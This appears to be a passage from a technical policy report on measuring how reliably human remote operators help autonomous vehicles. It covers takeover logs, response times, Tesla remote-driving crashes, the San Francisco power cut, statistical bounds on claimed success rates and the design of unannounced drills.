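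The researchers who built these databases are cautious about applying the figures elsewhere. Kim and colleagues write that HuREX data suit operators with the same procedures and control interface as those in the simulator, and that an analyst has to account for any differences. Chang and Franklin would adjust simulator results even for real events in nuclear plants, since stress and crew composition may differ. The gap is much wider between a control room crew following a written procedure and a remote assistant with a few seconds of video from a street in Austin.

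A figure from another industry can still serve as a first estimate until local results arrive. One method that analysts have applied to SACADA data does this with a weighted average:

updated error probability = (first estimate × weight + failures) / (weight + attempts)

The weight is the number of attempts that the first estimate counts for. Suppose a developer borrows an error probability of 1% and then finds that its own operators got 10 of 200 test requests wrong, or 5%. With a weight of 100, the updated figure is 3.7%. With a weight of 10,000, it is 1.1%, so the poor local results barely change the estimate. Some SACADA analysts set the weight as low as 0.001, so that any available data almost entirely determine the estimate. A developer that wanted credit for measured performance would have to use a similarly low weight.

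### Objections and replies

Real demands on operators may be too rare to measure how well they perform. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that highly trained operators seldom make errors, so observing enough errors takes a great many attempts. Simulators help because they can produce a freeway closure every ten minutes, but they can only present situations that somebody thought to include, as Salem showed. Where there is too little data, supporters of measurement would have the developer claim less credit for operators and make the vehicle do more. This could delay a safe fleet, but the fleet could still have the operators' help, because a company can employ them without crediting them in its safety case.

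Measurement also costs money. Chang and Franklin recount that when the NRC adopted a policy on risk assessment in 1995, commenters feared that collecting data would burden plants for little benefit. The agency agreed to avoid unnecessary burdens and never made collection compulsory. SACADA avoided this burden by giving instructors software that made their training work easier and produced the data as a by-product. Remote operators already work through software that can log every request and reply, so recording their work should be cheap, and most of the expense would come from deciding which answers were right.

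Another objection is that operators learn how to pass the tests. An operator who has seen the same staged school bus four times will do well on the fifth, even if they would handle a real one badly. Testers can vary the scene and count each operator's first attempt separately. SACADA's method groups tasks by their conditions, so a developer could use it to combine results from many different scenes without repeating any. New staff and new software would still make old results less reliable, which is a reason to keep testing.

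Operators may also try harder when they know someone is watching. The NRC panel's rule against preparing a crew prevents rehearsal, but the crew still knows it is in a demonstration. Unannounced drills are meant to remove that knowledge. An announced test is still useful to an assessor, even if its results are flattering, because it limits what a developer can plausibly claim. If operators who know about a test succeed 97% of the time, the developer has little basis for crediting them with 99% when a real demand comes without warning.

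## What records of real takeovers can show

Records of real takeovers avoid some weaknesses of a test, because nobody chose the scenes and the operators were doing their ordinary work. In their replies to Senator Markey, all seven companies say they log what their remote operators do, so a developer that wanted to measure its operators' performance would already have much of the data. Whether it could calculate a success rate depends on what the logs contain and which cases it counts.

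### What a record needs

Suppose a robotaxi meets a flooded junction at night and stops with its rear end in a traffic lane. A remote operator suggests a way into a side street, and the car takes it. A usable record of that takeover would look something like this:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Time the need arose | 22:14:00, when the car stopped partly in the lane |
| Request | 22:14:06 |
| Connection | 22:14:15 |
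| Operator's input | 22:14:33, a path into the side street |
| Machine's action | Moves off at 22:14:36, clear of the lane at 22:14:48 |
| Time available | About 60 seconds |
| Operator's workload | 30th request that hour, four more waiting |
| Outcome | No contact, but one driver braked hard |
| Who judged it | A reviewer from outside the shift |

The takeover succeeded, but it took 48 of the roughly 60 seconds available. The operator used only 18 of those 48 seconds.

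Most of these entries come straight from the software's clocks, but a reviewer has to judge when the need for help arose and how much time was available. Nobody is on board to note when the need arose, so the reviewer has to work it out from the car's sensor recordings. The time available is even harder to judge because nothing hit the car. The reviewer has to estimate when something would have, based on how often traffic used the lane and how far away a driver could see the obstruction. A reviewer who already knows that help took 48 seconds and ended well may be tempted to decide there was a minute to spare, so it would be better to make this estimate before looking at the operator's part of the recording.

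The record should include workload because requests have to wait when every agent is busy. McNamara writes that Waymo has about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of more than 3,000 cars. Suppose a power cut stops 200 of those cars at dark traffic lights, every agent is free and qualified, and each request takes 15 seconds to handle. The first 70 cars get an answer after 15 seconds and the last 60 after 45. Without the workload entry, a reviewer might blame the agents for delays that occurred because the company had too few of them. Zoox must already have some of this information, since Nalevanko writes that it monitors how busy its operators are and, if necessary, reduces the number of available robotaxis, brings in more staff or moves sessions to another centre.

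Other companies' logs cover different parts of the list. Aurora starts recording a session when a specialist opens its remote assistance tool, according to Interiano. The truck's own log presumably contains the earlier request, but a reviewer would have to combine the two records to find out how long the truck had waited. A request that nobody opened would have no session recording. DuPuis writes that May Mobility adds its operators' proposals to the vehicle's log and records the operators' screens, but does not keep the raw data streamed to them. A reviewer would therefore depend heavily on the screen recordings to see what an operator saw.

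Someone also has to decide whether the operator was right. Waymo measures its agents on correctness and handling time, and uses a sample of events to find gaps in their knowledge. According to Steakley, trained leads at Tesla audit randomly chosen help requests and judge whether the operator took the correct actions. A reviewer inside the company may judge fairly, but an outsider would need to know what the reviewer counted as correct. Random audits can support an estimate of the error rate across all requests, but a company that mostly reviews sessions that drew complaints will overestimate it.

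Records for other robots need the same entries, though the time available to intervene may depend on different things. A warehouse arm that can't grip a parcel can usually wait behind its fence, so a slow response only delays the work. A delivery robot that stalls on a pedestrian crossing needs help before the lights change. A two-legged robot carrying a load downstairs may leave almost no time to intervene, because it has to keep balancing and can't simply switch off.

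### Completed sessions

Motional evaluates its operators partly on "successful completion of assistance interactions", according to Wempe, who does not define the phrase. On the simplest reading, an interaction is complete once the operator has replied and the machine has moved on, so the agent who gave the wrong answer about the Austin school bus would have completed one.

A session can also count as complete when the answer comes late. If the car at the flooded junction had waited four minutes with its rear end in the lane, the log would still show a request, a reply and a car driving away. Those entries would be the same even if another driver had swerved into oncoming traffic in the third minute.

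Counting completed sessions can also penalise good decisions. If someone is lying under the car, an operator is right to tell it to stay where it is and send a colleague to collect it, but the trip remains unfinished. Wempe writes that when Motional's remote staff cannot resolve a situation, the vehicle stays in its minimal risk condition and the company may send people to it. A company that scored such cases as failures would give its operators a reason to move cars that should stay where they are.

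Handling time has a similar weakness, since a quick wrong answer scores better than a slow correct one. Waymo measures correctness alongside it, which helps. But if timing starts when an agent opens the request, handling time also leaves out the wait before that. For a safety case, the reviewer should count only responses that were both successful and on time.

### Which cases to count

The credited intervention rate is a share of demands, but a company's log lists requests, many of them harmless, and omits every missed demand.

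The difference could be very large at Waymo, whose cars resolve the vast majority of their requests before an agent answers. Suppose a fleet has the following month, with all the numbers invented:

- The cars send 10,000 requests and resolve 8,000 of them before an operator answers. In 10 of those 8,000 cases the car gets it wrong and drives into danger that a prompt answer would have prevented.
- Operators answer the other 2,000 requests. Of these, 1,900 are harmless, and the operators handle them all properly. The other 100 are demands, and the operators resolve 90 of them correctly and in time.
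- The cars meet another 40 demands without sending any request.

The company could calculate at least five success rates from that month.

| What the company counts | Successes | Cases | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All requests, treating every one the car resolved as a success | 9,990 | 10,000 | 99.9% |
| Answered requests | 1,990 | 2,000 | 99.5% |
| Answered demands | 90 | 100 | 90% |
| Answered demands and the 10 the cars got wrong | 90 | 110 | 82% |
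| All demands, including the 40 missed ones | 90 | 150 | 60% |

Each figure is arithmetically correct. The first mostly reflects how well the software resolves its own questions, and the second reflects how well the operators handle routine work. Only the last is the share of all demands that the operators resolved. They left 60 of the 150 demands unresolved, but applying the 99.5% figure to all 150 in a safety case would give an estimate of fewer than one.

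A developer can still use the 90% figure for the 100 demands that operators answered, as long as it counts the other 50 as failures at earlier steps. In the four-step chain, the cars recognised 110 of the 150 demands (73%), and operators answered 100 of those 110 before the car acted by itself (91%). They then resolved 90 of the 100 (90%). Multiplying the three rates gives 60% again, assuming the cars carried out every correct instruction.

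It is reasonable to leave out requests that a car resolved correctly, because it didn't need a human's help. But when a car withdraws a request, the log may look the same whether the car then did something sensible or dangerous, so somebody has to check what it did next. In the invented month, only one withdrawn request in 800 ended badly, so a reviewer who checked 200 at random would probably find none that did.

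Missed demands are harder to find because there is no request to start from. A company can look through crash reports, complaints, calls from the police and sudden braking by nearby drivers, but these sources contain only the cases that a person or sensor noticed. Reviewing random stretches of driving avoids that bias but is very slow. If the 40 missed demands were spread over 800,000 hours, roughly a month of driving at Waymo's pace in February, there would be one every 20,000 hours. A team that watched 1,000 hours would have about a 5% chance of seeing even one. The number of missed demands a company knows about is therefore a minimum, and a success rate based on it may be too high.

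McNamara writes that Waymo tracks requests for remote help by city and time of day to plan its staffing. But all seven companies refused to disclose how often their remote operators intervene, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey.

### Response times and deadlines

The total response time covers all four steps of the chain, from the moment the need arises until the intervention takes effect. Transmission delay, or latency, is only the time the request and the reply spend travelling over the network. McNamara makes the same distinction, explaining that Waymo's average of "a matter of seconds" includes both latency and the time the agent takes to review and answer the request.

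The table shows the one-way transmission delays that the companies gave the senator or his staff, in milliseconds.

| Company | Typical delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 150 for US centres, 250 for centres abroad (medians) | No figure |
| May Mobility | 100 to 140 | 500 |
| Zoox | No figure | 333 |
| Nuro | 200 | No figure |
| Motional | 300 from the car, 80 to the car | No figure |
| Aurora and Tesla | No figure | No figure |

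Senator Markey's staff criticise Waymo for using centres in the Philippines, partly because messages take two-thirds longer to reach them. The extra delay probably matters little for remote assistance. A question and its answer together spend about half a second in transit when the agent is abroad, 0.2 seconds more than when the agent is in the United States. If the whole exchange takes five seconds, that difference is 4% of it. Waiting for a free agent and making the decision are likely to take much longer. The staff also acknowledge that no research or federal standard has identified a dangerous latency for remote assistance.

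Remote driving is more sensitive to delay because the operator steers by the video. The staff cite research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. At 10 mph, the maximum speed at which Tesla lets its operators drive, a car covers about 1.3 metres in that time, which could easily be the gap between a parked car and a wall. Tesla, the only one of the seven companies that allows remote driving, unfortunately gave no latency figure. Steakley says the system verifies the connection's quality before accepting commands, but she gives no threshold.

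Typical figures cannot support a credit of 0.99, because that credit depends on the slowest responses. Consider two invented operations centres, each with an average response time of six seconds:

| | Centre North | Centre South |
|---|---|---|
| Response times | Always 6 seconds | 4 seconds in 95% of cases, 44 seconds in 5% |
| Average | 6 seconds | 6 seconds |
| Median | 6 seconds | 4 seconds |
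| On time if 20 seconds are available | 100% | 95% |

South has the better median, but it is too late for one demand in 20, so its credit could not exceed 0.95 even if its operators never made a wrong decision. A median is particularly uninformative here because it doesn't show how slow the slower half of cases are. Waymo's median of 150 milliseconds would be the same if nearly half of its messages took ten seconds, though that is very unlikely.

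What a safety case needs is the probability that a response is both correct and on time:

P(timely success) = P(correct and R ≤ T)

A response is late if R, the total response time for a demand, exceeds T, the time available for it. For a credit of 0.99, late and wrong responses together must account for no more than 1% of demands. A developer therefore has to know how long the slowest 1% of responses take, and has to measure those times during demands.

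The worst-case figures from May Mobility and Zoox come closer to what is needed, but they cover only transmission. They also depend on how each company measured them. A week of driving in one city will probably produce a lower maximum than a year in ten cities, and a message that never arrives has no delay to record. If the company left out dropped connections, a robotaxi could lose its signal for 40 seconds in an underpass without affecting a worst case of 333 milliseconds.

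The time available to respond also varies. Suppose half of South's demands leave 10 seconds and half leave 60. A response after 44 seconds is then too late only for the urgent half. If the 5% of South's responses that are slow fall evenly across both kinds of demand, 2.5% of its responses are late. If they all fall on urgent demands, perhaps because a storm causes both the danger and the queue, 5% are late. Separate charts of response times and deadlines would look the same in both cases, so a developer has to record the response time and the deadline together for each takeover.

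Withdrawn requests can also make response times look better than they are. Suppose South's cars resolve their own routine questions after 10 seconds without an answer. Operators then never answer the requests that would have taken 44 seconds, so every routine answer in the log takes four seconds. A car that cannot resolve its own question still has a one-in-20 chance of waiting 44 seconds. The developer can correct this by keeping each withdrawn request in the data as "no answer after 10 seconds". Statisticians call this a censored observation and have standard methods for using it. South's developer would at least see that one request in 20 was still waiting after 10 seconds.

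Waymo's average may have this problem. It measures the time until the car receives a response, so it presumably leaves out the vast majority of requests, which the car resolved before an agent answered.

### Crashes with a Tesla operator in control

Federal crash reports contain public accounts of some takeovers that went wrong. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* requires certain companies to report crashes that caused an injury or certain property damage if an automated driving system was in use within 30 seconds of the crash. The report form's field for the type of driver or operator includes the option "Remote (Commercial / Test)".

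That option does not show who was driving. NHTSA's *SGO 2021 01 Data Element Definitions*, written for an earlier version of the order, defines it as someone outside the vehicle who is "capable of providing remote driving, fallback, and/or assistance". An operator who only gave advice would also fit. A reader needs the company's written account of the crash to find out what the operator did.

In the latest count, *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, the independent blogger Motorhead (2026) used NHTSA data that ran to September 2026 and found 43 Tesla robotaxi crashes since July 2025. A remote operator was driving in five of them. The details below come from Lambert (2026), in *Tesla remote operators keep crashing its ‘Robotaxis,’ data shows*, and Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026).

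| When and where | What happened | Speed | Marked as remote |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025, Austin | The car would not go forward. The operator accelerated, turned left, and drove up a kerb into a metal fence. | 8 mph | No |
| January 2026, Austin | A safety monitor asked for help with navigation. The operator drove into a construction barricade. | 9 mph | No |
| May 2026, Houston | The car had stopped in a dead-end road. The operator drove it onto a grassy slope and into a hidden tree stump. | 2 mph | Yes |
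| August 2026, Dallas | The car had stopped between a concrete mixer and a parked SUV. The operator moved it forward into the SUV. | 0.4 mph | Yes |
| August 2026, Austin | The operator drove down an alley between a utility pole and a dumpster, and hit the dumpster. | 1 mph | Yes |

The first two crashes came to light only in May 2026, when Tesla stopped redacting its written accounts. Each car had a safety monitor aboard and no passengers, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. Anyone who searched the data only for the remote code would have found three of the five crashes.

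All five speeds were below the 10 mph limit that Tesla described to the senator, and the three most recent crashes caused only property damage. The limit probably makes crashes much less severe, though it does not prevent an operator from hitting a tree stump.

The five takeovers were probably not all demands. The car in Houston had stopped at the end of a residential road and needed help getting out. Nothing in Tesla's account suggests that anyone was in danger while it stood there, so the operator was providing service help and caused a minor crash while doing so. In a safety case, crashes like this are more useful for estimating the added hazard rate than the credit. For remote driving, that rate is the number of remote drives per million hours multiplied by the share that end in a crash.

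Every remote takeover in Tesla's crash reports ended in a collision, as Lambert points out and Loynds (2026) repeats in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*. This would be true of even the best operators, because a company does not file a crash report when a takeover goes well. Five crashes would amount to one in every ten remote drives if Tesla's operators had driven remotely 50 times, but one in 1,000 if they had done so 5,000 times. Electrek acknowledges that nobody outside Tesla can calculate the rate, because the company does not disclose how often its operators intervene.

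The federal data do not fill that gap because NHTSA does not require companies to report how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles travel. NHTSA warns that it has not adjusted the crash counts for either. The count of failures may also be incomplete, since companies do not have to report near misses or scrapes below the damage threshold.

Crash rates can also be calculated per mile. According to Motorhead, Tesla's fully driverless fleet had covered nearly 2 million miles by the end of September. Three of the five crashes happened after that service began in January. If all three involved driverless cars, that is about one remote-driving crash per 650,000 miles. This rate helps show how much remote driving adds to the fleet's crashes, but it is a poor measure of how well the operators drive, because it would be the same whether they crashed three times in three remote drives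 or three times in 3,000.

Motorhead also reports that none of the more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox since 2021 describes a remote operator driving. Neither company lets its operators drive, so this is expected and does not show that their operators make fewer mistakes. If a Waymo agent's wrong advice led to a crash, the report would describe the on-board system as driving. Nalevanko says that Zoox's crash reports would mention any part its remote operators played, but a researcher would have to read the written accounts to find it.

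Tesla could calculate how often remote driving ends in a reported crash. Steakley writes that the company logs all remote actions, so it should be able to count how many times its operators drove a car between July 2025 and September 2026, then divide the five reported crashes by that number. To estimate a credit as well, Tesla would have to identify which of those drives were demands and check whether the operator moved the car to safety in time.

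## How many takeovers are needed to support a claimed rate

After a developer identifies its demands and judges how each one ended, it can calculate how high a success rate the record supports. Operators who fail one demand in ten on average would still succeed in ten out of ten about 35% of the time, so that record doesn't rule out a 10% failure rate.

### A record without failures

Suppose operators succeed at each demand with the same probability p, and the outcome of one demand has no bearing on the next. The probability of n successes in a row is then pⁿ. To find how many demands a claim needs, set this probability to 5% and solve for n:

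pⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(p)

For a claim of 0.90, n is 28.4, which rounds up to 29 demands. If the operators' true success rate were 0.90 or lower, they would complete 29 demands without a failure less than one time in 20, so a developer with that record can claim a rate of at least 0.90 at 95% confidence. A claim of 0.99 requires 299 demands without a failure, and a claim of 0.999 requires 2,995. The number required is roughly three divided by the failure rate.

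Operators need a true success rate well above the claimed 0.99 to have a good chance of passing a test that requires 299 demands without a failure. They would pass only 74% of the time with a true rate of 0.999, and 22% of the time with 0.995.

### What a failure costs

A failure doesn't rule out a claim, but the developer then needs more demands to support it. The table shows how many are needed at 95% confidence.

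| Claimed success rate | No failures | One failure | Two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 0.95 | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 0.99 | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.999 | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |

*Binomial Distribution* (Collins, 2010), a US Army Research Laboratory guide, also gives the figures 29 and 46. Its summary lists them for 95% reliability at 90% confidence, but they are correct for 90% reliability at 95% confidence.

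These numbers come from the exact binomial (Clopper-Pearson) bound, which is the lowest success rate still compatible with the data at the stated level of confidence. Operators with that success rate would have a 5% chance of doing at least as well as the real ones did. In the invented month described earlier, operators resolved 90 of the 100 demands they answered. The bound for that record is about 84%, so a developer should not credit them with a 90% success rate for that step.

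Simpler formulas can give badly wrong results for small samples. The usual textbook method adds or subtracts a multiple of the estimated standard deviation from the observed rate. Lu (2020), in *Estimating Instrument Performance*, a guide from the US standards agency NIST, applies a version of this method to 17 successes in 20 trials and gets an upper limit above 100%. With no failures, the estimated standard deviation is zero, so the basic formula would put the true rate at exactly 100% after only five successes in five trials. Lu recommends exact or Bayesian methods for small samples.

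A developer also has to count its failures. Suppose it restarts the count after every failure until it gets 29 successes in a row. Operators with a true success rate of only 0.85 would produce such a run after about 740 demands on average, and the developer would wrongly claim 0.90.

### Operators who differ and failures that cluster

The calculation assumes that every demand is an independent trial. But an operator who misunderstands a type of road sign may get it wrong 20 times. A developer therefore learns less from 20 sessions by one person than from one session each by 20 people.

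Survey statisticians correct for this with a multiplier:

multiplier = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of sessions per operator, and ρ is the within-operator correlation, which measures how similar the outcomes of one operator's sessions are. The correlation is zero if outcomes don't depend on who handles a demand. With 20 sessions per operator and a correlation of 0.05, the multiplier is 1.95, which raises the number of demands needed from 299 to about 583.

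A correlation of only 0.05 would arise if one operator in six failed 6% of demands and the others never failed. The average success rate of this workforce would be 0.99. Fifteen randomly chosen operators, with 20 sessions each, would have no failures about 15% of the time instead of the intended 5%. The multiplier is only a rule of thumb. For this workforce, 24 operators and 480 sessions in total would be enough.

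Adding sessions without adding operators helps only up to a point. If sessions by the same operator have a correlation of 0.05, ten operators can't provide the equivalent of more than 200 independent sessions, however long they work. This limit matters less if the safety case covers only those ten people, but most companies hire new operators. A developer also can't estimate the correlation from a record without failures, because such a record shows no difference between operators.

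Failures can share a cause outside the control room too. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, explain that a sudden change in driving conditions could lead a vehicle to make several mistakes in a row. When three Waymo cars entered the same closure on Highway 101, the event was closer to one observation than to three. Salako and Zhao also find that in some scenarios a failure-free record should give an assessor less confidence than a record with some failures. A long run of successes may only mean that successes cluster, and that the conditions in which failures cluster have not yet occurred.

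### Separate rates for separate hazards

A developer can have a large overall record and still know little about a rare hazard. Suppose operators resolve 1,000 demands without a failure, and 20 of those involve school buses. The whole record supports a rate of 0.997, but the 20 school bus demands alone support only 0.86. A developer that applies the overall figure to school buses assumes that operators handle them as well as everything else. The wrong answer in Austin gives an assessor good reason to doubt that assumption.

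The log should also record the type of each error. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study a monitor that either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes, and that can err by intervening needlessly or by failing to intervene when it should. They show that if the log records only that an error occurred, even a deliberately cautious analysis can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. A remote operator can likewise hold a car back for no reason or wave it past a school bus, and a log that marks both as "incorrect" doesn't show which error occurred.

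Salako and Muhammad restrict each calculation to an "operational slice", such as dry urban roads in daylight at a given speed with one software version. *CUBICS* (2026) similarly estimates failure probabilities separately for each situation. Separate estimates require more data. Supporting a success rate of 0.99 for each of five hazards takes 299 failure-free demands per hazard, or 1,495 in all, and each claim still has its own 5% risk of error. To be 95% confident that all five are right, the developer needs about 459 per hazard.

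### The San Francisco power cut

Records from ordinary operation are a particularly poor guide to what happens when many vehicles need help at once. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from remote assistance before going.

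Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), published within days, says that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but that a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog and delayed some responses. In a later filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) said the surge began at about 5 pm. Some cars waited at dark junctions for an agent to reply, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

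Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. In more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself, and in the rest, people retrieved it. Waymo points out that some stops were due to ordinary traffic, so 1,593 is not a count of late answers. The figure also counts stops rather than cars, although SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled.

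City records show some of the consequences. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on those calls, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. A disabled Waymo car stopped an ambulance on its way to a call, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Cars request help through a separate channel, but according to SFCTA, Waymo blamed the surge in requests for delays on both channels at a city hearing in March. The company declined to say how long its cars had blocked traffic or how many cars it had per remote operator. Outsiders therefore know that cars queued for help, but not how long they waited.

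Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. The two are hard to separate because the software determines how often cars request help. Waymo says it introduced the confirmation requests early in its deployment and that they had worked in smaller outages. As a fleet grows, the same policy can produce more requests than the operators can handle.

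This can happen quickly. In an invented example, an operations centre has ten operators, each request takes 30 seconds to handle, and an answer is too late if it takes more than 60 seconds to reach the car. The centre can handle 20 requests a minute and normally receives four, so almost every answer is on time. During a power cut, requests arrive at 30 a minute for an hour, and the queue grows by ten a minute.

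| Minutes into the surge | Requests waiting | Wait for a new request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 30 seconds |
| 10 | 100 | 5 minutes |
| 30 | 300 | 15 minutes |
| 60 | 600 | 30 minutes |

Every request that arrives after the first minute gets a late answer. Once the surge ends, the operators need more than half an hour to clear the backlog, and new requests are answered late for most of that time. In total, about 1,900 answers are late. Over a year, with some two million requests, the centre still answers 99.9% on time. That average is correct, but using it to predict response times in the next power cut would give the wrong result for nearly every car.

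More routine data would not help, because the surge counts as one observation however many cars took part. To support even a 0.90 chance of coping with a surge, a developer would need 29 comparable surges without a failure, and no city is likely to provide that many. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports that dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in San Francisco's Presidio after the fireworks on 4 July 2026. The reported causes were heavy traffic and, for some cars, running out of power, which are different problems from waiting for confirmation at dark signals.

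A developer can instead calculate its capacity and cut the number of requests. In the example, 15 operators would have kept up. Waymo now has an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, and it can mark a region as blacked out so that its cars send fewer requests. Both measures seem sensible, but to check them an assessor would need the peak request rate and the number of operators on duty.

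New state rules will provide only part of this. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) explains that companies must now report immobilised vehicles, including whether several were immobilised at once. But a vehicle counts only if somebody has to retrieve it or drive it, in person or remotely. A car that blocks a junction for 15 minutes while it waits for advice and then drives away would not count. More than 96% of the December stops ended with the car driving on.

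### Adding evidence from before deployment

A developer usually knows something about its operators before they respond to their first real demand, for example from training tests. Bayesian methods combine this knowledge with the field record. The assessor first uses the knowledge to assign a probability to each possible success rate (the prior), then updates those probabilities with each observed success or failure.

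Choosing a full prior is hard, and the choice matters most when failures are rare. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Bishop and colleagues introduced in 2011, may need only one statement from the assessor, such as "I am 90% confident that these operators succeed at least 99.9% of the time". The method uses whichever prior fits that statement and gives the claim the least support.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, work out what that worst prior looks like. For a record without failures, it contains only two possible success rates. One is exactly the goal in the assessor's statement, here 0.999. The other is effectively the claimed rate itself, say 0.99, where a system that misses the claim is hardest to tell from one that meets it. After n successes, the assessor's confidence in the claim is at least:

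confidence = θ × gⁿ / (θ × gⁿ + (1 − θ) × cⁿ)

In this formula, θ is the prior confidence that the operators meet the goal, g is the goal and c is the claimed rate. With θ at 0.9 and n at 83 successes, gⁿ is 0.920 and cⁿ is 0.434. The confidence is then 0.828 / (0.828 + 0.043), or 95%. The assessor needs 83 demands without a failure, compared with 299 under the zero-failure rule.

A less confident assessor needs far more.

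| Prior confidence in a rate of 0.999 | Demands without failure to support 0.99 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 83 |
| 50% | 326 |
| 10% | 569 |

Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for fatal accidents. A standard calculation requires 275 million miles without a fatality to show that driverless cars are as safe as human drivers. Their method requires 69 million if the assessor starts out 90% confident that the cars are a hundred times safer than human drivers, and 476 million if only 10% confident.

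One objection to this method is that its conclusion can come from the prior rather than from evidence. An assessor who starts out 95% confident that the operators meet the goal can make the claim without any field data. Supporters can reply that every assessment relies on judgement, and that this method at least states that judgement as a number others can dispute. That is an advantage, but the number can still be wrong.

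For remote operators, a high confidence figure would be hard to defend. Zhao and colleagues are considering cars with simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify by conventional means, but nobody can verify a person that way. The error rates that nuclear analysts use for trained crews don't suggest that good training normally produces 99.9% success. An assessor with 50% confidence in that goal would already need 326 demands, more than the zero-failure rule requires.

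A failure also removes most of the benefit. If the 90% confident assessor also rules out failure rates below one in 10,000 and one demand then fails, the same method requires 539 demands to support the claim of 0.99, instead of 83. The exact binomial bound would require 473.

A prior is conservative only for a particular claim. Salako and Muhammad (2025) stress in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* that the worst prior for one claim may not be the worst for another. A developer who uses the prior above to predict whether the next 1,000 demands will all succeed may get too optimistic an answer.

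### Old data after a change

Every calculation so far assumes that the success rate stayed the same while the developer collected the data. New software changes which situations reach the operators. A redesigned screen can make a hazard easier or harder to see, and assigning more cars to each operator lengthens the queue.

The strict response is to restart the count with each software update. According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), tests support a reliability claim only if they used the same version of the software. The fleet in the earlier example, which drives as much as Waymo's, meets 20 demands a week. If it got new software every six weeks, it would collect 120 demands per version, which support a rate of 0.975 at best, so it could never establish 0.99.

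If the change was small, an assessor can use conservative Bayesian inference to keep some of the old evidence instead of discarding it all. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a driverless car that has operated through a winter and now faces a summer in the same city. The assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter. In that case, 200 summer scenarios without a failure give 84% confidence that the car fails less than once in 1,000 scenarios. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises this to 90%, about as much as 120 more summer scenarios would, so each winter scenario counts for about an eighth as much as a summer one. Beyond a certain point, more winter data add almost no confidence.

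That exchange rate depends on their assumptions, and the car's software stayed the same throughout, so a developer can't simply apply it to a new release. The amount of evidence needed also depends heavily on how sure the assessor is that the new conditions are no worse. Zhao and colleagues consider a company that has driven 69 million miles without a fatality in one city and wants to make the same claim in another. If the assessor is 99% sure that the second city is no worse, the company needs about 19 million more miles there, compared with about 170 million if the assessor is 80% sure.

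Assuming that performance is no worse after a new release is especially risky for remote operators, because a release that makes the fleet safer can leave them with harder cases.

### Which rates ordinary operation can support

The table below applies the clustering multiplier of 1.95 and assumes no failures. The large fleet has 20 demands a week. The small fleet has 100 cars that each drive 70 hours a week, which gives 0.7 demands a week at the same invented demand rate.

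| Claimed success rate | Demands needed | Large fleet | Small fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 57 | 3 weeks | 1.6 years |
| 0.99 | 583 | 7 months | 16 years |
| 0.999 | 5,840 | 5.6 years | 160 years |

A large fleet can support a rate of 0.90 from about seven months of ordinary operation, even for a hazard that makes up only a tenth of its demands. It can support an overall rate of 0.99 over the same period if the software, screens and staffing stay much the same and the operators hardly ever fail. If the operators' true rate is 0.995, they will probably have some failures, and the developer would typically need about 1,200 demands before allowing for clustering. The fleet can support a rate of 0.99 for individual hazards only if they are among the most common.

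Fleets like these could not support a claimed rate of 0.999 this way, because their software would change many times in the 5.6 years it would take. A small company can barely support 0.90. In either case, routine records could not show how operators would cope with a citywide power cut.

Developers with safer software get less evidence about their operators because there are fewer demands, but they also need less credit. If demands become ten times rarer, a credit of 0.90 leaves as few unresolved as 0.99 did before, and supporting it takes about a tenth as many demands. The large fleet would still take about as long to collect them, because they arrive a tenth as often. The developer would also have to show that demands, including missed ones, really are that rare.

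## Whether unannounced drills predict performance in real emergencies

If a fleet needs remote help too rarely to test it, the developer can run unannounced drills. It could stage a school bus or a flooded underpass every day, though its cars might need help with a real one only a few times a year. It would also know the right response and the deadline in advance, whereas a reviewer has to reconstruct both after a real takeover.

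A developer wants to claim that its operators would perform well in real emergencies. A good score in unannounced drills may not support that claim, because operators may behave differently in drills.

### Building a drill

Take the question from Austin, whether a school bus has its signals on. A company could build a drill around it like this:

1. Choose a recording of a car that stopped near a school bus, and check the full sensor data to see whether the signals were on.
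2. Write down the acceptable answers and the deadline.
3. Put the request into the live queue at a random time, under the name of a car that does not exist, and let the software assign it as usual.
4. Send the operator's reply to a recorder, so that it cannot reach any vehicle.
5. Score the reply for correctness and for the time since the request appeared.
6. Tell the operator at the end of the shift, and go through the recording together.

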